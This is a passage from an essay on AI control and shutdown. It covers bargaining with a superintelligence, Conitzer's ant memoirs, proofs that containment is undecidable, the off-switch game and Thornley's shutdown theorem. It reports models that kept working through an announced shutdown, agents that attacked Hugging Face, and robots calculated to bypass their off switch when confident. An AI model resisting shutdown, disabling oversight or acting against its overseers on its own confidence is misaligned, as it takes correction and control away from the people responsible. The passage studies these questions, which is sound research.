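People would have to offer at least as much as it could take from them, which is hardly different from surrender.

Trade might give a system that was better than people at everything a reason to leave some work to them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in court. But this shows only that trading with people is better for the system than ignoring them. The lawyer would gain even more by taking her secretary's house, and courts and police much stronger than she is prevent her from doing so. Nobody would have that power over a superintelligence, unless other systems of similar strength had their own reasons to enforce the law.

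Bargaining suits AI systems that might lose a fight with people, and people may be able to control many of those anyway. Bargaining could still prevent a destructive conflict or give people time to develop better methods of control. But if a system invests what people pay it, its chance of winning may grow until the payments are no longer enough to keep it from fighting.

### Can people wrong a willing servant?

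A much stronger system would keep its side of a bargain only if it wanted to, so developers might try to build one that wants nothing except to serve. It would have no reason to resist and no wish to be free. People might still wrong it by keeping it in service, but only if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. The other two arguments don't depend on moral status, because a good safety record is just as reassuring if the system feels nothing, and a bargain requires only that the system has goals.

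Chesterman distinguishes between granting legal personhood because it is useful and granting it because the recipient deserves it. He thinks neither reason is strong enough yet for AI. Roman law treated slaves as property, and English common law treated a married couple as one person, the husband. Slaves, women and indigenous peoples won full recognition only through long struggles. Chesterman warns that comparing machines to these groups could trivialise what they achieved, because a machine can simulate suffering without being able to suffer. Neil Richards and William Smart, whom he cites, use the term "android fallacy" for the assumption that a machine has moral agency because it behaves socially.

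People could make a serious mistake either by freeing an AI system or by keeping it as a tool. If they free a system that feels nothing, they give up useful work, and perhaps their own safety, for nobody's benefit. But keeping a system that does have interests as a tool may wrong it on an enormous scale, since a developer can run millions of copies.

Suppose, then, that the servant has moral status and enjoys its work. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer uses seven invented memoirs to imagine humans whom ants have aligned with the ants' interests. In the first, a human who is building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, runs to help kill an anteater with his spear, and goes back to work deeply satisfied. Nothing about his life frustrates him, but many readers will pity him, as Conitzer expects, because they know what free humans can do.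 Conitzer warns that the analogy may break down here, and argues neither for nor against freedom for AI.

A human who spends his life serving ants misses the other lives that humans can lead, but a machine built to serve may never have had another life open to it. Its developers would not have built it if they had not wanted a servant, so it is hard to say that they made it worse off.

But the servant's contentment is weak evidence that he is willing, because the people who benefit from his work also decided what would make him content. The evidence would be better if he had learned about other ways to live, had been able to change his own wishes, and still chose the ants. Owners who allowed this could be more confident that he was willing, but they could no longer guarantee that he would stay. Gillen expects this kind of reflection to make a deferential AI stop deferring. Anyone who wants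 permanent service therefore has a reason not to find out whether the servant would agree to it.

Even if permanent service is wrong, some kinds of control may not be. Doctors can quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, if the danger is real and they keep checking whether it has passed. People could similarly restrict a dangerous AI for a time without shaping its wishes to suit themselves. The moral objection to designing a mind to serve for ever is therefore much stronger than the objection to keeping an off switch.

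### Humans who serve ants

Conitzer wrote the memoirs mainly to ask whether loyal service by a far superior mind would be good for those it served. He assumes the ants can make humans do what ants want, as ants understand it. The memoirs differ in how much freedom the humans have.

| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea how to stop it |
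| 2 | Anything that increases their satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies so that they can kill them |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time, but help only in familiar ways | They identify a deadly fungus, but colonies still collapse |
| 4 | Study the world and inform the ants, but never intervene | The ants learn where to find food, but cannot understand infectious disease |
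| 5 | Act on what they have learned, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal drug |
| 6 | Anything that leaves ant hills and the ants' surroundings as they are | They fill other planets with scientists to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything humans do | A council of humans argues about what that is |

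Conitzer compares the humans who may only inform the ants to Bengio's Scientist AI. These humans are safe in the sense that they never act, but the ants die of a disease that the humans understand well.

If the ants limit the humans to things ants can understand, they lose most of what the humans could do for them. If they don't, they can't tell whether the help is any good. The anteater farms leave the ants worse off, by their own standards, than they would be without humans. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

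The council tries hardest to do what the ants would want, but it also leaves them with the least control, because its members, though entirely loyal, run everything. It decides that the ants would probably like some of them to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Nobody can ask the ants whether they would want this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. If the council simply gave the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

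Rule by a superintelligence might be acceptable if there are moral facts that it could discover. Conitzer thinks people who believe in such facts may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he adds that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. People who would object to that want more from a ruler than being right about morality.

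Conitzer concludes that none of the arrangements seems completely satisfactory, though he allows that people might settle for one of the less ambitious ones. Settling would be less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the fungus would presumably have killed the ants even without humans, and humans who only build bridges and fight off anteaters still do the ants some good. Such limited service wastes most of what a superior mind could offer, but it is much better than anteater farms.

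The ant comparison also assumes an extreme gap between people and AI. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a less extreme kind of AI in mind, such as one that is far better than people at a few dangerous things. People facing such a system would be like ants that could ask what an antifungal drug was, test it on one colony and stop if that colony got worse.

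## Whether control is impossible in principle

Before people decide whether to aim for permanent control of AI, it would help to know whether it is possible. Some researchers claim to have proved that it isn't. Others call it impossible only because they can't see a way to achieve it. Yudkowsky meant only this by the word, according to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A proof is much stronger evidence than not being able to see a way, but it holds only under its assumptions.

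### A perfect harm checker

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used this proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained.

They begin by supposing that somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, called HaltHarm, with two steps:

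1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

T can't hurt anyone during the first step, so HaltHarm is harmful only if it reaches the second, which happens only if T stops. In symbols,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on input I

Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore use it to find out whether T stops on input I. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T and I, so no such checker can exist.

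For example, T might search for an odd perfect number and stop if it finds one. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. For centuries mathematicians could neither find an odd one nor prove that there are none. A harm checker that was always right could have settled the question by judging whether HaltHarm was dangerous.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a quicker argument. A program could contain a copy of the checker, use it to check itself, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so whatever the checker answers will be wrong. This is the same trick as Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!", but it is effective here because the claim it refutes is about every possible program.

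Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it can do at least one thing that harms people. Containing it with certainty would then require the impossible checker. They accept that people could still use an imperfect checker, whose error rate might be arbitrarily small but never zero.

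The proof is sound, but it is about predicting what a program will do. Although no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop by itself, a person can stop it after an hour by unplugging the computer. So the result limits oversight much more than the off switch, although a shutdown after an hour would be too late to prevent harm done in the first minute.

### Refusing what nobody can check

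The proof also doesn't rule out checking the particular programs people want to run. Even Yampolskiy notes that it covers only arbitrary programs. This was the main reply from CSER, a Cambridge University research centre that studies threats to human survival. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

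Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard checking can be, but later work on the puzzle supported CSER. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most marks on a blank tape before it stops, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 marks, written in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other programs of that size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record holder was the busy beaver. But the work needed grows without limit as programs get bigger, so people won't get far beyond this size with the same approach.

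Developers could take advantage of this by running only programs they have proved safe. As long as they had defined harm correctly, they would never approve a harmful program, but they would also reject many harmless ones that they couldn't prove safe.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. There are infinitely many such systems, so the restriction isn't necessarily narrow. They also describe a filter that works on any model that always finishes its answers. A second program, the judge, checks each answer before anyone sees it and replaces bad ones with a harmless stock reply. The filter doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works, but someone has to write the judge. A judge that rejects probabilities above 1 is easy to write. One that recognises a disastrous economic policy is harder,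 and Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice.

The filter's guarantee covers one answer at a time. When developers run a model in a loop to make an agent, the agent may never finish, and a series of acceptable answers may add up to an unacceptable plan. Melo and colleagues propose to fix the first problem, that the agent may never finish, with a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. Their approach therefore suits tools and Drexler's time-limited services much better than agents that run indefinitely.

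Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They think that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world, so developers couldn't limit themselves to programs that are easy to check. CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that developers could build even a superhuman AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER seems right about this. An accountant with a pencil and enough paper could work through any program ever written, but her job only requires her to do accounts. A very complex AI could still be unpredictable in practice, and CSER regards its unintended effects as a serious source of risk.

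### Finite machines

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a model always finishes and its input has L bits, people could in principle check it by trying all 2^L inputs. But 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, already allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real computers, the amount of computation needed to check a model is therefore a bigger problem than undecidability.

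Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite memory doesn't solve the problem of verifying AI. He compares the task to solving chess by working backwards from every possible ending. This is possible in principle, but chess has about 10^44 positions and no existing computer could finish. He also uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can certify every property that holds in all finite structures, even though people can check a property in any one structure by exhaustive search. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method of verifying highly capable AI can always be right, always give an answer and always be fast enough to use.

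This result concerns the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that some properties are easy to check and that systems nobody can certify may still be safe. The part about all finite structures also covers more than most owners need, because a company runs its AI on particular computers, and there are only finitely many possible computers below any given size. He answers that a system that rewrites itself may turn into a configuration nobody has checked, so the result matters mainly for successors.

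### Sixteen responses to a thousand faults

People who could predict every fault might still have too few ways to respond. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how much trouble they would be left with. Let D be the number of different disturbances, R the number of available responses and O the number of different outcomes. Taking logarithms to base 2 measures each of them in bits:

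log₂ O ≥ log₂ D − log₂ R

The law holds when no single response can turn two different disturbances into the same outcome.

Suppose that a power grid can develop 1,024 faults, each of which needs a different response, and that its operators have 16 responses. However clever they are, the operators can keep all the lights on after at most 16 of the faults, one for each response. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so the 1,024 faults must lead to at least 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 different outcomes. In bits, that is 10 − 4 = 6.

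People may still be able to control a machine that can do more things than they can. The law applies to the number of outcomes, regardless of how bad they are, and 63 of the 64 might be no worse than a flickering lamp. People can also add responses, often by using other machines, or reduce the number of disturbances. Following Luuk, they might cut an AI agent's reach from 1,024 actions to 32, lowering the minimum number of outcomes from 64 to two.

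With an off switch, people don't need a separate response to each of the 1,024 disturbances, because switching the machine off stops it whatever the disturbance. But if they pressed the switch every time, they could never use the machine, so they need to know when to press it. If 24 of the machine's 1,024 possible actions are harmful and people can't tell which, they must either allow all 24 or give up the 1,000 harmless ones too. An off switch therefore reduces the number of responses people need, but it requires better information, which Wiener's patient with ataxia lacked. Switching the machine off must also be safe, which it isn't if the machine is running a ventilator.

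### Why an uncertain robot would wait

People also need the machine to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would have a reason to do so. They imagine a robot whose only aim is to get a human what she wants, though it isn't sure what that is. The robot has thought of an action, and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch.
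- It can shut itself down, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers and she always chooses correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot should therefore leave the switch alone, even though it places no value on obedience itself.

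The general rule, with U for the action's value and E for the average over the robot's beliefs, is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of choosing after learning what U is, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand. Choosing afterwards is never worse on average, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice tells the robot something about U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever it was doing, the robot would learn nothing from it and gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to the lightning.

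The robot stops deferring if it becomes confident enough and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, and the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. Acting is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, so the robot bypasses the switch.

| The robot's confidence | Her error rate | Act | Shut down | Defer |
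|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | about 9.4 |

With these payoffs, the robot that is 60% confident would keep deferring until the error rate reached almost 43%, but the one that is 99% confident would stop at about 2%. People would sometimes want a robot to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off halfway.

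They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is larger when the robot is less certain, and smaller when her decisions have little to do with what is good for her.

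Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send the robot a message about her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

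Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to people, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Even a well-designed robot may defer less over time, because it becomes more certain as it learns about people, while people keep making mistakes at about the same rate.

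### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

If the robot's beliefs are accurate, people lose nothing on average when it stops deferring, since they get 9.7 when it acts and 9.4 when it defers. The researcher Ryan Carey has objected that its beliefs may be wrongly specified. Suppose the robot in the example is 99% confident that the action is good, but the true probability is only 60%. It acts, expecting a value of 9.7, but the people it serves get −2 on average. If it had deferred, they would have got 5.3, even with their mistakes.

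Reaching for the switch might not help them either. The robot knows that the human is wrong 5% of the time, so after seeing her try to stop it, it would still put the chance that the action was good at about 84%. It would expect carrying on to be worth about 5 and conclude that she had probably made a mistake. If its designers had made it give the danger a probability of zero, no amount of protest could raise that probability.

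So uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to future work. They also pointed out a second problem. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her use of the off switch. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

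The game shows that intelligence and deference can go together, contrary to the third step of Wiener's argument about slaves. The robot could be far cleverer than the human and still do better by waiting for her, as long as she has information about her own wishes that it lacks. But it was designed to pursue only what she wants, and the theorem doesn't show how to train a machine to do that.

### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

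Developers could try to make a machine accept shutdown whatever its other goals are. Nate Soares and three colleagues set out the problem of building such a machine in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

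Developers could reward an agent for being shut down, but they would have to set the reward exactly equal to what the agent expects to gain by continuing, and change it whenever that expectation changed. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent. If shutdown is worth 8, the agent has a reason to disable the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 12, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so badly that somebody else does.

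Even then, the agent would only be indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the best that Soares and his colleagues could achieve. Such an agent would have no reason to resist being shut down, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken button, so it would fail the third requirement. This is a problem with one way of designing goals, and it doesn't show that every other way would fail.

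### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more general in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that somebody will press it, or make it more likely. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
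- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if a gamble offers one prize instead of another that it regards as equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it would do later and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. So it leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

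Thornley's theorem, like the argument from instrumental convergence, is troubling because it applies even to an agent that only wants to do good. But it also suggests a solution, which is to build an agent that lacks the relevant preference.

### An agent with incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it would prefer a one-day run in which it collects four coins to a one-day run in which it collects three. But it would have no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run, whatever happens in each.

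Lacking a preference between two things is different from regarding them as equally good. Suppose the agent thought that five coins in two days were exactly as good as three coins in one day, and also exactly as good as four coins in one day. Then three coins in one day would have to be as good as four, which the agent denies. So its preferences must be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options at all, even as equal. People may have gaps like this too. Someone who can't choose between being a doctor and being a pianist usually still can't choose if the hospital offers an extra £10 a year, although the £10 would decide the matter if she thought the two careers were exactly equal.

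In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square, collects coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. They scored the agents partly on neutrality,

−Σ P(length) log₂ P(length)

which is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length. With two lengths, the maximum is one bit. They also scored usefulness, which compares the coins that the agent collected with the most it could have collected in the time it had. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible on both.

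Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 99. An ordinary agent would extend the game and collect 99. A neutral agent would extend it only half the time and collect an average of 50, yet it would get a perfect score for usefulness because it did as well as it could in each length of game. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make the loss as large as one likes.

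A hospital robot that had no preference between recharging and running flat would be annoying, but people could plug it in themselves. More generally, people rather than the machine could decide how long it should run. This loses the most value when only the machine has the information that a longer run would be valuable. The grid-world results also don't show whether developers could train the same pattern into a language model, or whether the pattern would last if the model reasoned carefully about its own preferences.

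### A dog told to drop it

Such a sacrifice is worthwhile only if machines would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows they would. When his dog picks up something disgusting in the street, it prefers to eat it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop when someone asks it to.

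A request to stop could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. As in the off-switch game, it is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it obeyed or ignored the request, so it wouldn't satisfy Thornley's assumption that interfering with the button doesn't matter in itself. Thornley defends that assumption because he thinks it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after they have begged it to stop.

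This is a good reply for an agent that cares at least a little about people. But the switch matters most when developers have failed to produce such an agent, and the example of a tame dog is less reassuring then. Thorstad also considers only shutdown requests that would prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. An agent might respect those requests and still resist people who wanted to replace it with a cheaper model.

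Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argued that a trained agent is likely to resist shutdown because training does not fully determine which goal it learns. Many different goals would produce perfect behaviour in the situations the agent meets in training, and they assume that it is equally likely to learn any of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move to other states that it can keep returning to. For every goal that favours shutting down, there is another that swaps the value of being shut down with the value of one of those states. Under this second goal, the agent will stay on if it cares enough about the distant future. Adding more such states adds more goals that favour staying on, so with enough of them the chance that the agent shuts down becomes arbitrarily small.

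The assumption that all these goals are equally likely is very hard to believe, though the mathematics may be right. Thorstad compares the assumption to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal might well steal an albino snake, because he had never come across one before. Language models do apply much of what they learn to new situations. Gillen's shipbuilder worried, more plausibly, that the ocean might differ from the lake in some way that mattered.

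Experiments can't yet settle how much this matters. In one that Thorstad discusses, some leading models often kept working through an announced shutdown, but nearly always complied once their instructions put shutdown above everything else. The models were solving mathematics problems, and nothing terrible would have happened if they had carried on.

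## Whether some machine thought must lie beyond human understanding

The impossibility proofs concern what a program will do and leave open whether people could understand its reasons. Reasoning that uses concepts no human could ever learn would be worse for permanent control than reasoning that is too long to read or takes some study to understand. The existence of such reasoning is also the hardest to prove.

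### The monkey and the electron

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey, for instance, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees human minds as biological products too, so he would expect them to have their own blind spots.

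His main example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but thinks people can never conceive of that property. He adds that a mind unable to grasp an explanation might still notice that one was needed, as a child can wonder about a question whose answer is beyond her. An overseer who noticed this would at least know that she was missing something.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People may be able to state a theory, test it and calculate with it even if they cannot grasp it intuitively. Hardly anyone can picture a particle in two places at once, but physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to predict what particles will do. McGinn's evidence is that consciousness baffles people, which shows at most that the true theory would feel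 strange. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, also objects that McGinn offers an intuition rather than an argument, and ignores the sciences whose limits he claims to define.

Predictions of this kind have failed before. John Locke thought that the true science of matter would always be out of reach, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. But Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn hasn't shown that there are things people can't represent. They don't claim to have shown that people can represent everything. Their distinction is good news for oversight, because an engineer who can calculate that a bridge will fall doesn't need a feel for the theory behind the calculation.

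### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. In one of their invented examples, a pattern inside the network is active when the model continues a tune, transforms a shape, extends a series of numbers or writes certain kinds of sentence, but nobody can say what these tasks have in common.

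One argument that some machine thought may lie beyond human understanding is based on counting. Every description, whether in words, equations or code, is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could list all descriptions in order of length. A distinction is a way of dividing the network's internal states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem by Georg Cantor implies that no list could contain all the ways of dividing them, so some distinctions have no description.

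A real network has finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, and then every distinction has a description, if only a very long one. With N states there are

2^N

distinctions. Twenty units that can each be on or off have about a million states. To record which group each state belongs to takes about a million bits, as much as 130,000 characters of text. Most such records can't be shortened much, because there are too few short descriptions to go round. Fewer than one in a thousand can lose more than ten bits.

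But nearly all these distinctions are arbitrary, and a network does not use them. The ones it does use all follow from its parameters, so the parameter file already describes them. That file may be a terabyte long, and reading it would not help a person understand them. Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar point about converting a network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

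Yampolskiy's own counting argument is that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is right if full understanding means holding a complete copy of the other mind. By that standard, nobody understands a bucket of water either, since nobody can keep track of its molecules. People still understand the water well enough to boil an egg, because they need to know only a few quantities, such as its temperature.

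Counting therefore shows only that there is room for unlearnable concepts. Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, truth and refusal, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly looked for familiar ones. Many of the methods start with a human label and search for a matching pattern, so an unfamiliar concept could be there without anyone having noticed.

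### A proof thirty-five careers long

Reasoning can also be too long for a person to follow, even when every step is easy. Suppose an AI produces a proof with a billion steps, each of which takes a person ten seconds to check. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need almost 1,400 years to check it all, or about thirty-five careers of forty years each.

A team of 1,400 people could check the whole proof in a year, but each person would see only a small piece. Together they could confirm that the proof was correct, but none of them could explain why the theorem was true. Some steps might also depend on forty earlier results at once, far more than anyone can keep in mind, so a checker could verify such a step on paper without seeing how the results fit together.

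Mathematicians already have experience with proofs that are hard to grasp in full. In the early 1980s they announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof, by about a hundred authors, ran to more than 10,000 pages and turned out to have a gap that nobody closed until 2004.

Computers can now do much of this checking. According to Pierucci and colleagues, about ten thousand AI agents exchanged millions of messages to produce OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody needs to read those messages to check the result, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

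Few of the things an overseer wants to know can be stated in Lean. When investigators tried to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, no program could certify the agents' reasons as it could certify a proof. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and the volume was itself an obstacle.

Sometimes a better explanation can replace a long piece of reasoning with a short one. Adding up every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, at five seconds a step, would take nearly two months without sleep. But the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, so anyone who knows this formula can write down 500,000,500,000 at once and see why it is right. An AI could help people by looking for such short cuts, though a given piece of reasoning may not have one.

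### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any explanation is closed to people. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, in passages that readers discuss in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. His case starts from the theory of computation:

1. A brain, like an ordinary computer, can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.
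2. Whatever another mind does when it thinks is also a computation.
3. People can extend their speed and memory, with pencil and paper, with computers, and perhaps one day with additions to the brain.
4. So no other mind can think in a way that is closed to people for ever.

In Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that even if a better mind had special hardware for certain concepts, an artificial device could do the same job. The hardware would still be some kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by signals, and the device could send the same signals. He also thinks that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by changing its brain neuron by neuron. On this view, McGinn's monkey has the right sort of brain but lacks the right program.

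Deutsch's argument is much weaker where it goes beyond hardware. He says that if people were unable to understand something for any reason other than speed and memory, the world would not be explicable, a view he likens to believing in the supernatural. But McGinn says that consciousness does have a natural explanation, which humans can't reach. Deutsch needs a reason to think that whatever has an explanation has one that humans can grasp, and the ability to carry out any computation doesn't give him one.

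A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 6,300 years to work out a single token, and might still have no idea why it was "the" rather than "a". One reader of Deutsch makes this objection about calculations in an endless notebook. Another says that if a person relies on pencil and paper for most of the work, the understanding belongs to the person and the notebook together rather than to the person alone.

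That second reader accepts that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly improved his brain. But he doubts that his improved self could explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could have explained semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. For oversight, enhancement might therefore only replace one gap in understanding with another. A few enhanced people would understand the AI, but everyone else would have to understand the enhanced people.

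Universality also puts no limit on how long understanding will take. Deutsch concedes that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. Patel raised a more ordinary limit. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought that, brain damage aside, they could if they were willing to learn a whole culture of physics and mathematics first. Even if he is right, that takes years. If people needed five years to learn the concepts of each new generation of AI, and a new generation arrived every year, then after ten years they would have mastered two generations out of ten. Deutsch's argument therefore doesn't answer Wiener's old worry that understanding comes too late.

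Researchers who study the inside of networks need a weaker claim than Deutsch's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it weak explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. The strong version is that they can understand all of it. The paper doesn't argue for either version, but warns that interpretability research will run into an insurmountable obstacle if even the weak one is false. The weak version may be enough for science but not for oversight, because if people understand 99% of what a system does, the remaining 1% could include a plan that overseers needed to know about.

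### Would every learner find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a more specific reason to hope that machine concepts will be familiar. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different learners to roughly the same concepts. A gear contains an immense number of atoms, but predicting its effect on the rest of a gearbox requires only the angle through which it has turned. A human, a Martian or a neural network predicting the gearbox's behaviour would therefore have good reason to use that angle.

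*Natural Latents* (2025) turns part of this into mathematics. Suppose two people each watch a thousand different tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias, Λ, satisfies two conditions. Once someone knows it, one set of tosses, A, gives no further help in predicting the other, B:

P(A, B | Λ) = P(A | Λ) × P(B | Λ)

Either set alone is also enough to estimate Λ well. The paper proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate a concept into another's terms, provided that the two agree in their predictions. The agents would still have to work out which of their words match, which is hard.

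The proviso matters because people worry most about systems that predict much better than they do. If an old theory was right about some part of the world, its concepts should survive in a better theory. Einstein's theory left astronomers with the concept of a planet and added curved spacetime, a concept no earlier astronomer had. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a better predictor's new concepts will have counterparts among people's old ones, so people's concepts are more likely to be available to an AI than the AI's are to people.

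The hypothesis could be false in several ways. Detailed simulations might show that distant effects often depend on thousands of details that no short summary captures. Networks trained separately on the same world might learn different concepts and predict it equally well. Or they might agree on concepts that no human shares, which would support the idea that the world's structure leads learners to certain concepts, but remove most of the reason to expect that people could understand the networks.

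Similarity between language models and people is a poor test of the hypothesis by itself, because the models learned from human writing. Smell may be a better test, because people have few words for it. Pierucci and colleagues cite a neural network's learned map of odours that also predicts how distantly related animals respond to them. This gives the hypothesis some support, but only for one sense.

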